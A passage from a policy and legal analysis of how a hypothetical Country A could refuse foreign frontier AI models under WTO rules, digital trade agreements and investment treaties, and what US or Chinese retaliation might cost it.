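Customers reach Model S over the internet and receive answers, so it is most naturally a service. The journal article *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* argues that classifying generative AI in general as a good is untenable. However, a robot that runs on Model S is a good, and a refusal that kept it out would also have to comply with GATT and probably the TBT Agreement. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) reports in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that governments already notify the WTO's TBT Committee of their AI rules, but she considers it unsettled whether AI fits the agreement.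 Model W is harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good or a service. A cloud firm that runs the model for paying customers clearly supplies a service.

Chander (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that GATS covers any government measure that affects trade in services, regardless of the technology, even if its negotiators in the early 1990s never had AI in mind. China lost a dispute over whether its commitments on audiovisual products covered electronic distribution, because general terms in a commitment can come to cover new technology.

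Chander also argues that how a company produces a service can matter under trade law. Regulators often judge a service by its process, for example when they license engineers based on education and experience. This comparison would help Country A defend refusing Model S because of how the developer contains its test agents. A requirement about process would look unusual for steel but fairly normal for a professional service.

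### What Country A has promised

Under GATS, each state lists in a schedule the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. Two of the main duties, market access and equal treatment with domestic suppliers, apply only to the listed sectors. Country A's lawyers therefore need to work out which sector Model S belongs to. Data processing is probably the closest match for a general chatbot, and by Chander's count at least 77 countries have made commitments on it.

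Many schedules use a United Nations classification from 1991, and each service should fall under only one heading. Suppose a foreign company uses Model S to diagnose skin cancer through a phone app. Chander thinks the app would probably count as a medical service, even though it also processes data. If Country A has opened data processing but not medicine, it could refuse the app without breaking a market-access promise, but refusing the chatbot might break one.

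States can also open a sector by accident. In *US–Gambling*, a case brought by Antigua and Barbuda, the United States argued that it had never meant to open its gambling market. But it had listed "other recreational services" without excluding gambling, and it lost this point. In what follows, we assume that Country A has opened data processing without limits and that the panel puts Model S in that sector.

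### Why a full ban counts as a quota of zero

In listed sectors, GATS forbids limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas". The American laws in *US–Gambling* banned remote gambling without specifying a number, so the United States argued that they were not quotas. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in 2005.

The Appellate Body reasoned that the word "form" couldn't limit the clause to laws that state a number, because the clause also covers monopolies, which GATS defines to include those that a government creates "in effect". Zero is also a quantity, and 1993 guidelines on writing schedules had described a nationality requirement as equivalent to a zero quota. The original panel had pointed out that the American reading would lead to an absurd result, since a law banning all foreign services would escape the clause because it contained no number.

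The panel found that a state with an unlimited commitment on cross-border supply may not prohibit even one means of delivery. The WTO Appellate Body let this finding stand because the United States had not separately challenged it. Country A therefore couldn't avoid the problem by banning Model S over the internet while admitting it from a local data centre.

The ruling has many critics. A commentary published by the American Society of International Law objects that the ruling stretched the word "quota" to cover a rule about how companies supply gambling, for example in person rather than online. *A Gambling Paradox* argues that a ban applying equally to domestic and foreign companies is not a quota.

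Country A has a better argument than the United States had, because any number of developers may enter its market once they provide the assurance. The requirement resembles a medical licence more than a quota. But this holds only if developers can realistically meet the requirement. If Country A demanded one of the higher audit levels that are not yet feasible, no frontier developer could enter, and a panel would have good reason to treat the requirement as a quota of zero.

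### Equal treatment, procurement and payments

GATS also requires Country A to treat foreign suppliers in listed sectors no worse than its own suppliers of "like" services. Chander explains that services are alike if they compete with each other, although there is little case law on what this means in practice. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on sanctions against AI, suggests that consumers may not regard harmful and harmless AI products as alike. That seems doubtful for Model S, since a bank choosing a chatbot might compare Model S with a rival that has an assurance.

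The safest course is to demand the same assurance from domestic developers. That alone isn't enough, because Country A has no frontier developer, so a threshold based on training compute might cover only foreign ones. Chander warns that size thresholds can disadvantage foreign competitors in this way. Country A would have to show that the threshold reflects how dangerous a model is, and apply the rule to local firms that modify a powerful model such as Model W. But it doesn't have to compensate foreign developers for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign, such as the cost of sending staff to meet the assessor.

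Another duty, most-favoured-nation treatment, forbids a state from favouring one WTO member over another. It applies even in most sectors that a state has not listed. If Country A accepts test results from the UK's AI Security Institute, it has to give other states a fair chance to show that their institutes are as good.

For goods such as robots, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) also requires governments to restrict trade no more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. A panel would ask whether a safety standard for the robot could achieve that aim without a ban.

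A procurement ban avoids most of these problems. Under GATS, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, market access and both equal-treatment duties do not apply when government agencies buy services for governmental purposes. The exemption does not cover services that an agency uses to supply something commercially. A ban on buying office software for a ministry would therefore be exempt, but a ban on buying software for a public hospital that sells treatment to private patients might not be. Some states have made separate promises under the WTO's procurement agreement.

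In listed sectors, GATS also forbids restrictions on international payments for current transactions. If Country A orders banks to reject payments to the developer, it will need an exception for that order too.

### How the necessity test works

Article XIV of GATS excuses measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, or to maintain public order. The public order exception requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. An AI system that helps with CBRN weapons could threaten both life and public order. An agent that might escape human control in a hospital threatens life, while one that might disrupt banks more clearly threatens public order.

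The panel then applies the *necessity test*. It considers the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade, then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. The measure doesn't have to be indispensable, but the WTO Appellate Body requires it to be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful.

Country A would have to present evidence that its refusal meets this standard. It would not have to rule out every possible alternative, but if the complaining state proposed one, Country A would have to show that it wasn't reasonably available. It could do so by showing that the alternative would be prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult, or would not provide the level of protection that Country A had chosen.

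The United States passed this part of the test on appeal. The panel accepted that remote gambling posed special risks of fraud, money laundering and underage betting, because it is fast, anonymous and easy to set up. But it ruled against the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua first. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that ruling because the result of negotiations is unknown and so can't be compared with a law. Country A therefore wouldn't have to exhaust talks with the United States or China before refusing a model.

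Country A could easily show that its aim is important, but it would find it hardest to show that a refusal contributes to that aim. A refusal helps a lot against escaping AI agents and chemical attacks inside Country A, but does almost nothing directly against an epidemic that starts abroad.

Country A could also argue that the refusal puts pressure on the developer to make the model safer everywhere, but this argument is weaker because the pressure contributes nothing unless the developer gives in. The complaining state could apply the reasoning about uncertain negotiations to the refusal itself. Country A might reply by citing *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*, a 2007 case about an import ban meant to reduce the diseases and fires caused by waste tyres. Brazil didn't have to prove that its ban had already worked, only that it was suited to making a material contribution over time. But the tyres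 were in Brazil, whereas much of the danger from Model S is outside Country A. Country A should therefore base its legal argument mainly on the refusal's protective effect, even if the government cares more about bargaining.

The complaining state would probably propose alternatives like these.

| Alternative | Country A's reply | Strength of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Model S only in hospitals, power grids and similar services. | Everyone else could still ask it for help with a weapon. | Strong for weapons, weak for escaping agents |
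| Make the developer filter dangerous requests. | Nobody outside the company has checked the filter. | Strong until an outside team has tested it |
| Admit Model S now and demand the assurance within a year. | The public would bear the risk for that year. | Strong if early tests look worrying, otherwise moderate |
| Accept tests by a trusted foreign institute. | They may not cover the same dangers. | Weak if the tests are similar |

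Finally, the opening words of Article XIV forbid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and disguised protectionism. The United States failed at this step in *US–Gambling*, because one of its laws seemed to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. Country A could lose in the same way if it refused Model S but ignored an equally dangerous model that a local company had built from open weights.

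### Bans under scientific uncertainty

Country A may have to act before anyone knows how dangerous Model S is. The closest precedent is *EC–Biotech*, in which the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions on genetically modified products. Chander likens this dispute to a hypothetical ban on AI decisions about insurance claims.

The panel ruled against the European side in 2006 on two main grounds. European authorities had in effect stopped approving new products from June 1999 to August 2003, which caused undue delay. Six member states had also banned products that already had European approval, without risk assessments to support the bans. The defence relied on a clause that permits provisional bans when there is not enough scientific evidence, but the panel rejected it because European scientific committees had already been able to assess the products. The panel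 did not decide whether the products were safe.

The treaty behind this ruling covers food safety and animal and plant diseases, so it would not apply to an AI service. GATS has no equivalent clause on provisional bans, but a panel might still reason similarly about necessity. If a government institute had tested Model S thoroughly and found that it gave little help with weapons, Country A would struggle to defend a refusal by pointing to uncertainty. It would have a stronger case if the only evidence were as inconclusive as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

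The clause on provisional bans also requires a government to use the evidence it has, look for more and review the ban within a reasonable time. Country A could adopt these conditions voluntarily to make its refusal look less arbitrary. It should also avoid delay, because GATS requires authorities in listed sectors to decide on complete applications within a reasonable period. An understaffed assessor could cause a breach by deciding too late, even if its decision was sound.

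### When the security exception applies

GATS and GATT also have a *security exception*, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. Under GATS, the action must relate to supplying the armed forces or to nuclear materials, or be taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers duties under the United Nations Charter.

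The first ruling on this exception came in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. Russia argued that panels had no power to review its decision. The panel accepted that a state may define its own security interests if it does so in good faith, but held that a panel must decide objectively whether an emergency exists. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* explains that the panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. Political and economic disputes aren't enough unless they affect defence, military interests, or law and public order. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was widely known, affected their border and had led other countries to impose sanctions.

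In December 2022, the United States lost a group of cases about its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. It had argued that the metals were vital to national security and that a worldwide glut threatened its producers. The panels held that an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in how severely it affected international relations, and that the glut did not qualify.

This makes the exception much less useful than some scholars had hoped. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* argued in 2021 that a situation like the one in Hong Kong was probably serious enough to justify European controls on surveillance technology. In December 2022, in a case about American labels for goods from Hong Kong, another panel ruled that the situation was not an emergency.

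The risk that Model S could help a terrorist is permanent and comes from a private product, so it is not a crisis between states. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify either, since OpenAI apologised and neither government treated it as a hostile act. Country A would have a much better case if a foreign state used Model S to attack its power grid during a military crisis. It would still have to show a plausible connection between the refusal and the attack.

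According to an article in Bot Populi, the exception is "extremely limited" for AI and governments should have more freedom, for example when someone uses AI to compromise critical infrastructure. The argument concerns a proposed agreement on electronic commerce that would copy the exception.

### Nuclear materials and duties to the Security Council

The clause on nuclear materials covers actions "relating to fissionable and fusionable materials or the materials from which they are derived". Country A could argue that a model relates to such materials if it explains how to enrich uranium. At best, this argument would justify blocking nuclear advice. It would not cover advice on chemical or biological weapons, and it would be a weak basis for banning a chatbot used mostly for unrelated tasks such as writing emails.

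The clause on the United Nations Charter is more promising when the concern is weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others to do so. States must also control related materials, including technology that could be used to design or produce such weapons and is covered by certain international agreements or a national control list. Country A could therefore put models with dangerous weapons capabilities on its own list and refuse them as part of its controls.

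No state had invoked this clause before a panel by 2021, according to *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*. On the chapter's reading, "in pursuance of" is a looser requirement than "necessary", so Country A might not have to prove that the refusal was the least restrictive option. However, the clause lacks the words "which it considers", so a panel could decide whether the refusal served a Charter duty. The complaining state would argue that the resolution obliges Country A to control weapons technology but not to keep out every chatbot that lacks safety assurances. Country A's answer would be much stronger if tests had shown that Model S could help someone make a weapon.

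| Circumstance in GATS | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the armed forces | Only for military uses of the model | Only for military uses of the model |
| Nuclear materials | Possibly, for nuclear advice | No |
| War or other emergency | Only in a grave international crisis | Only in a grave international crisis |
| Duties under the UN Charter | Plausible through Resolution 1540, but untested | No, unless the Security Council creates such a duty |

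GATS also lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Country A therefore wouldn't have to show a panel a model's instructions for making a nerve agent. But it still has to prove its case if it relies on Article XIV, so it might submit a summary from an independent laboratory instead.

### Refusing models because of where they come from

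If Country A refused every Chinese model but admitted American ones without any assurance, it would break its duty of most-favoured-nation treatment. Article XIV would offer little help, because it is hard to justify discriminating between two equally dangerous models. Country A could use the security exception only if its relations with China had deteriorated into an emergency.

Australia's ban on Huawei's 5G equipment raised similar issues. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* cites the scholars Zhou and Kong, who consider the ban unjustifiable under WTO law, and Voon, who thinks Australia would face significant challenges if China brought a complaint. The chapter takes a more favourable view of the legal case for restrictions that address real security threats.

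A ban on models from states without certified safety oversight is easier to defend. It treats states differently because of their policies, and the opening words of Article XIV forbid unjustifiable discrimination only between countries "where like conditions prevail". Country A could argue that conditions differ between a state with competent inspectors and a state with none. But a careful developer might work in a badly regulated state, and a complaining government would ask why Country A doesn't let that developer prove its own model safe.

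*US–Shrimp* is the closest precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. It lost in 1998, partly because it expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness, tried harder to negotiate, and won in 2001. Country A should therefore accept different forms of oversight if they work equally well, and offer talks to every affected state. Negotiations aren't part of the necessity test, but offering them to only some states can look like discrimination.

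### Goods made with uncertified AI

Trager and colleagues' proposal also covers goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. Suppose a foreign furniture factory uses Model S to plan its deliveries. If Country A turned away the factory's chairs, it would probably breach GATT's general rule against import bans. TBT might not apply, because it covers a product's characteristics and related production methods, and the delivery software doesn't affect the characteristics of a chair.

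The necessity test would be very difficult to pass. Keeping out the chairs would not itself make anyone in Country A safer from Model S, so the ban could contribute to safety only by putting pressure on the factory, the developer and their government. *US–Shrimp* offers some support because the shrimp weren't dangerous either. That support is limited because the United States relied on an exception for measures "relating to" conservation, which is easier to satisfy than the one for measures "necessary" to protect life.

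A robot controlled by Model S is different, because importing it would bring the danger into the country. Country A should therefore limit any rule on goods to products that run on the model or can't work safely without it.

### The dispute over whether such controls are lawful

In the legal appendix to their 2023 proposal, Trager and colleagues conclude that import controls on AI are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. They expect the importance of preventing serious harm to weigh heavily in favour of even quite restrictive controls. How much the controls would help prevent that harm, and whether there are alternatives, would depend on how the controls are designed. They think well-designed controls would probably pass the necessity test, mainly because these would follow internationally agreed standards, which the TBT Agreement encourages. They also think the security exceptions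 could help.

Others are more doubtful. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the EU AI Act's prohibitions could conflict with both agreements. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* identifies significant tensions between national AI rules and GATS. Chander thinks trade law leaves governments room to regulate foreign AI, but expects substantial disagreement about particular rules and suggests that internationally agreed frameworks might help.

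These views conflict less than they seem to. Breaking a trade promise isn't necessarily illegal, since an exception may excuse it, and Trager and colleagues make their prediction about controls that follow an international standard. No international body has yet set such a standard for AI risks involving CBRN weapons or loss of control, so a country that acts alone today can't use their strongest argument. They also seem optimistic in relying on the security exception after the steel rulings. But their general conclusion seems right for a refusal that applies to every developer, targets a danger inside Country A and ends when the developer provides a reasonable assurance. It is much less convincing for a ban on Chinese companies or on unrelated goods such as chairs.

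### What a ruling is worth without an appeals court

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, partly because it believes the body exceeded its powers, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal. Because no one can hear it, the ruling doesn't become binding, and the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void". The United States did it after losing the steel cases.

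If the United States won a WTO case over Model S, Country A could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can't currently hear appeals, and keep its refusal in place. If Country A won, the United States could block the ruling the same way, and might retaliate without the WTO's permission.

China belongs to a group of WTO members, including the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan and Brazil, that have agreed to let arbitrators decide appeals among themselves. If Country A also belongs to this group, China could obtain a binding ruling against a ban on Chinese models. At least within the WTO, refusing Model W from China might therefore be riskier for Country A than refusing Model S from the United States.

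WTO cases are also slow compared with AI development. *US–Gambling* took about two years from Antigua's complaint to the ruling on appeal, and *EC–Biotech* took more than three years at the panel stage alone. Developers would probably have replaced Model S several times by then. The WTO doesn't normally order compensation for past losses, so even a binding defeat might only force Country A to change its rules for later models.

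Country A still shouldn't ignore trade law. A well-reasoned panel ruling against it would worry lawyers in other governments, including those it wants to join the refusal. That would be true even if Country A kept the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### Designing a refusal that could survive a challenge

Country A's law should state the danger and the level of protection the country wants. For biological weapons, it could use the 40-hour requirement for filters from Model S's assurance file. A panel could then assess whether an alternative measure achieves that level. If the law referred only to "unsafe AI", the complaining state could more easily claim that a milder measure was enough.

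The government should also record the alternatives it considered. If it rejects a ban limited to hospitals and power companies, it should explain who that ban would leave exposed. Deciding on each danger separately would help, because the evidence might justify banning Model S as an agent in critical services but not as a chatbot, and a narrower refusal would restrict less trade.

Country A should apply the same requirements to domestic, American and Chinese models of similar capability, and accept equivalent evidence from any competent assessor. This would reduce the risk of discrimination and save developers from repeating tests. It would also limit the government's freedom to favour an ally, which some ministers may dislike.

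Country A could notify the WTO of a draft law and invite comments before it takes effect. Other governments could then propose alternatives while the law was still easy to change. But developers would also have more time to lobby, so the law should allow temporary refusals in an emergency, with a fixed date for review.

If Country A's lawyers are still worried about its promise on data processing, WTO rules allow it to withdraw or change the promise once it has been in force for three years, with at least three months' notice. Affected states may ask for compensation, usually better access to other sectors, and can go to arbitration if the talks fail. The United States began this procedure for gambling in 2007, after losing to Antigua. Country A could owe a lot of compensation if it withdrew the whole promise, because many states sell data processing. It should therefore try to exclude only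 frontier models that lack a safety assurance and leave the rest of the sector open.

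## Handling trade agreements and retaliation

A refusal that survives a WTO challenge can still breach another agreement Country A has signed. Many governments have signed newer trade agreements with chapters on digital trade, and some clauses in these chapters are stricter than anything in GATS. The United States can also retaliate against a refusal that breaches no agreement.

### Source code, servers and data flows

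The best-known clauses are in USMCA, which links the United States, Mexico and Canada, and CPTPP, which links Japan, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and other states, mostly around the Pacific. Neither the United States nor China belongs to CPTPP.

The first clause concerns source code, the text of a program as its programmers write it. USMCA, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), bars a government from demanding "the transfer of, or access to, a source code" as a condition for importing, selling or using software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code. A regulator may still require a company to hand over its code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as the regulator protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

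The CPTPP version, quoted in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, is narrower. It covers only "mass-market software", excludes software used for critical infrastructure and doesn't mention algorithms. But it has no express exception for investigations.

Such clauses were a response to governments that made foreign companies reveal their technology in return for market access. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation* notes that American trade officials saw demands for source code as part of this wider problem in China.

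The second clause, on servers, bars a USMCA government from requiring companies to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. The CPTPP has a similar ban but, unlike the USMCA clause, makes an exception for measures that serve a legitimate public policy aim.

The third clause protects data flows. Under both agreements, a government may stop companies from sending information across borders for their business only if the restriction is necessary for "a legitimate public policy objective". The restriction also must not discriminate arbitrarily or go further than the objective requires.

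A state can protect some of its laws from these clauses by listing those laws in the agreement. But Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* points out that the other members have to accept the list, so Country A can't add a new AI law on its own.

### Country A's demand for access

These clauses protect companies based in member states. An American developer of Model S can rely on USMCA only if Country A is Canada or Mexico. Japan made similar promises to the United States in a separate agreement in 2019. CPTPP would not protect the developer directly, although a subsidiary in a member state might be able to use some of the clauses.

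Most of the assurance file for Model S doesn't require source code. Testers can measure the model's knowledge, attack its filters and watch it work as an agent without reading the developer's code. An audit of the developer's monitoring and how it isolates test agents is more likely to require that code.

USMCA's exception for a specific examination should cover a code audit if Country A's regulator requests one developer's code for a stated reason. A rule that every developer must deposit its code before selling anything would look much more like the demand that USMCA forbids. The exception refers to disclosure to "the regulatory body", so a private auditor might not qualify. Country A could solve this by having the regulator request the code and hire the auditor to examine it.

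Nobody has settled whether model weights count as source code. Programmers don't write weights, which suggests that weights aren't source code, but a developer might argue that they express an algorithm. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review. Such a letter could confirm that regulators may inspect weights, or it could make inspection harder.

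| Demand by Country A | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| Test Model S with its filters off | No conflict | No conflict |
| Inspect the weights before sale | Unclear, but probably allowed in a specific examination | Probably no conflict |
| Deposit all source code before sale | Forbidden | Forbidden for mass-market software |
| Run Model S on local servers so that inspectors can disconnect it | Forbidden unless a general exception applies | Allowed if necessary for a public policy aim |
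| Block connections to Model S | Allowed if necessary for a public policy aim | Allowed if necessary for a public policy aim |
| Stop ministries from buying Model S | Outside the digital chapter | Outside the digital chapter |

Both agreements also contain general exceptions based on those in the WTO treaties. Their security exceptions don't list particular circumstances, unlike the one in GATS.

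Critics of the source-code clause worry about more than weapons tests. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech’s power grab* warns that it could impede efforts to regulate AI, and Bot Populi argues that any ban on demanding source code would threaten algorithmic accountability. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World’s Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) defends the clause because it protects companies' intellectual property. The clause seems less harmful for Country A's purposes than critics fear, because a model's behaviour reveals more about the danger than its source code does. The clause would matter more if the government wanted to inspect laboratories routinely.

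USMCA also affects refusals to host, because one clause bars governments from treating a website as the author of what its users upload when deciding who is liable for the resulting harm. A law that made a repository pay for every crime committed with Model W might therefore break the agreement. A criminal law against distributing Model W would be safer, because the clause doesn't stop governments from enforcing criminal law.

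### Claims by foreign investors

The developer can't sue at the WTO, but many investment treaties and the CPTPP let foreign investors seek compensation from a government before an arbitration tribunal. Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre in Country A, and the government then refuses it a licence because its main tenant has no safety assurance. The company could claim that the refusal was unfair or destroyed the value of its investment.

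In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), Mexican federal officials had assured an American company that it could build a hazardous-waste landfill. The municipality refused a construction permit when the landfill was almost finished, and the tribunal awarded the company about $16.7 million. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company lost a challenge to California's ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal considered the ban a non-discriminatory measure for a public purpose, and the government had not promised the company not to regulate the additive.

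These cases give Country A another reason to publish its safety conditions before anyone builds, and to stop its investment agency from promising licences. A tribunal would probably have little sympathy for an investor who knew the conditions and ignored them. But defending a case can be expensive even if Country A wins, and a tribunal can award damages even if it can't make Country A admit the model. Chinese companies can use these treaties too. Huawei began arbitration against Sweden in 2022 after Sweden excluded its equipment from 5G networks.

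### Promises to the United States

Some governments have made additional promises about American digital services in exchange for lower tariffs. In November 2025, South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in its digital laws, including its rules for online platforms, according to SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. It also promised to make it easier to move data across borders. The wider deal lowered the American tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%, and Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States.

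In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, the European Union promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large internet companies pay for the traffic they generate. Both sides also agreed to address unjustified barriers to digital trade. In return for the EU's commitments, the EU says, the deal limits American tariffs on most EU goods to 15%.

Neither promise clearly forbids a refusal on safety grounds. Korea could say that a barrier to an untested model is "necessary", and the EU could say that it is "justified". But no neutral panel will decide what these words mean, and if the United States disagrees, it can raise the tariff again.

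Both deals were under strain by late November 2026. Nicastro (2026), in *Put Korean consumers and small businesses first in platform debate*, reports with disapproval that the head of Korea's competition authority was urging lawmakers to pass a new law on online platforms. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the EU's rules, reports that a European Parliament committee was considering changes that could permit network fees after all. European leaders had also revived the idea of a tax on large digital companies.

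On 25 November, the United States proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with an alternative of up to 20%. An EU spokesman replied that the 15% ceiling must hold even when several tariffs apply, according to Antena 3's *Reacția UE, după ce Trump a anunțat noi tarife*.

### American tariffs over digital rules

The legal basis for American tariffs changed in 2026. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). 박's *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* (2026) reports that a temporary 10% tariff under a different law expired on 24 July.

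The US government now relies heavily on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *USTR Proposes New Tariffs Following Section 301 Investigations Into Manufacturing Overcapacity* (2026) explains that this section covers foreign practices that are "unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden American commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) must investigate, publish its findings and hear comments before it acts, but it can call a practice unreasonable even if the practice breaks no international agreement. So Country A's exporters might face a tariff even if its lawyers won every argument about GATS and USMCA.

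The clearest example is Brazil, which USTR began investigating in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026, USTR found Brazil had acted unreasonably by ordering American social media platforms to remove content and by favouring its own instant payment system, Pix. On 15 July, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods, which took effect a week later. The complaint also covered corruption, ethanol and illegal deforestation, so it's impossible to say how much of the tariff was a response to digital rules. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026) notes that USTR exempted many products, including some agricultural, energy and aerospace goods.

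An order to stop selling Model S would probably bother the American government more than an order to delete some posts. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) says USTR had already noted in its 2023 and 2024 reports that AI regulation could distort trade.

Many threats have not yet led to tariffs. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Trump announced a Section 301 investigation in July, after the EU fined Google 890 million euros under its competition rules for large platforms. On 28 November, Townhall was still urging him to open it formally. SBS, citing Politico, reports that USTR was preparing investigations of digital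 rules in the EU, Korea and Australia.

The US government may not need a new investigation to put pressure on some countries. On 25 November it proposed tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. For several, USTR gave two rates and would use the higher one if it found their commitments "unsatisfactory", according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). Korea's rate would rise from 15% to 25%, and Malaysia's from 18% to 25%. A government awaiting this decision might hesitate to annoy Washington over an AI model. None of these tariffs had taken effect by early December, and hearings begin on 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

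### Withheld technology and Chinese retaliation

The United States could also withhold chips or models, which is much faster than imposing a tariff under Section 301. The export order of June 2026 cut off two models on the day Anthropic received it. The threat would have to cover other American models or the chips for Country A's data centres, because withholding Model S would not hurt a country that had just refused it. If American models were worth 5 billion dollars a year to Country A and substitutes could replace only half of that, losing them would cost it 2.5 billion dollars a year.

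But American developers and chipmakers would lose sales too, and other customers might look for less risky suppliers. The US government could more easily delay a few chip licences, which would hurt Country A without making headlines.

If Country A refused Model W, China could restrict its exports of AI technology, rare earths or other materials, or buy less from Country A. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley and up to 218% on its wine, and restricted coal and other goods. An order to remove a free model would cost China little money, which might make a strong response less likely. But China threatened to retaliate for the American ban on DeepSeek in government systems, so it may care more about prestige than lost sales.

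### What retaliation would cost Country A

Suppose Country A exports goods worth 40 billion dollars a year to the United States, and the United States responds to the refusal by raising its tariff on them by 10 percentage points. This is the difference between the two rates proposed for Korea. Suppose also that each point reduces these exports by 1.5%. Country A would then lose sales worth

$40 billion × 10 × 1.5% = $6 billion

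The country loses less than the full 6 billion dollars, because exporters can sell some goods elsewhere and workers can find other jobs. If it loses 20 cents for every dollar of lost sales, the tariff costs it 1.2 billion dollars a year.

In the earlier example with 95% replacement, the refusal cost Country A 50 million a year and had a protective effect worth 100 million, a net gain of 50 million. The table compares this gain with the broad tariff and with a 25% tariff on selected goods worth 1 billion a year, using the same assumptions.

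| Millions of dollars a year | Broad tariff | Selective tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Exports affected | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost sales | 6,000 | 375 |
| Cost to Country A | 1,200 | 75 |
| Gain from the refusal without retaliation | 50 | 50 |
| Net result | −1,150 | −25 |

If the government put the chance of the broad tariff above about 4%, its decision would change, because the expected cost would exceed the 50 million it gained.

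A larger danger could still justify the refusal. The protective effect of 100 million dollars a year might come from a 0.1 percentage point cut in the yearly chance of an attack that would cost 100 billion dollars. To make up for both the broad tariff and the loss of Model S, the refusal would have to cut that chance by 1.25 percentage points. A government would find it very hard to show a reduction that large when so much of the danger comes from abroad.

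Retaliation also makes bargaining more expensive. In the earlier example with 70% replacement, six months of refusal cost Country A 100 million. Six months of the broad tariff would add 600 million. If the developer then provided an assurance worth 150 million a year, Country A would need nearly five years to recover its losses. The deal would make sense only if the developer's promise also covered the successors of Model S.

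All of these figures except the two tariff rates are invented, and the result depends mostly on how much Country A sells to the United States. If it sold 4 billion a year, the broad tariff would cost it only 120 million.

### Which states gave way

On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its new tax on digital services. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, the Canadian government gave way and announced that it would scrap the tax. But Trump broke off talks again in October, this time over a television advertisement.

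Australia has been much more stubborn. It introduced new charges for large technology companies in August 2026, although some Republicans had called for retaliation (Gao, 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*). In September, the Trump administration expressed "serious concerns" about an Australian bill that would make online services, including AI chatbots, reduce foreseeable harm. On 24 November, the Australian government agreed to toughen the bill. The maximum fine rose from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue (WFTV, *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law*). The communications minister, Anika Wells, said that Australia "won't take a backward step" on protecting children (The Straits Times, *US criticises Australia social media law as harming free speech*).

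Trade probably explains much of the difference. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Australia sends only around 5%. Australia had also recently outlasted barley and wine tariffs from China, a larger trading partner. Its barley growers found other buyers, though its wine producers had much more trouble replacing their Chinese customers. Australia did not withdraw its call for an inquiry into Covid-19, and China removed the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024.

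The EU and Korea fall in between. The EU made a promise on network fees but kept fining American companies. Korea's trade minister spent four days in Washington in July 2026, assuring politicians, Google and Apple that Korean digital rules did not target any country. His visit did not stop USTR from preparing an investigation, if Politico's report is correct.

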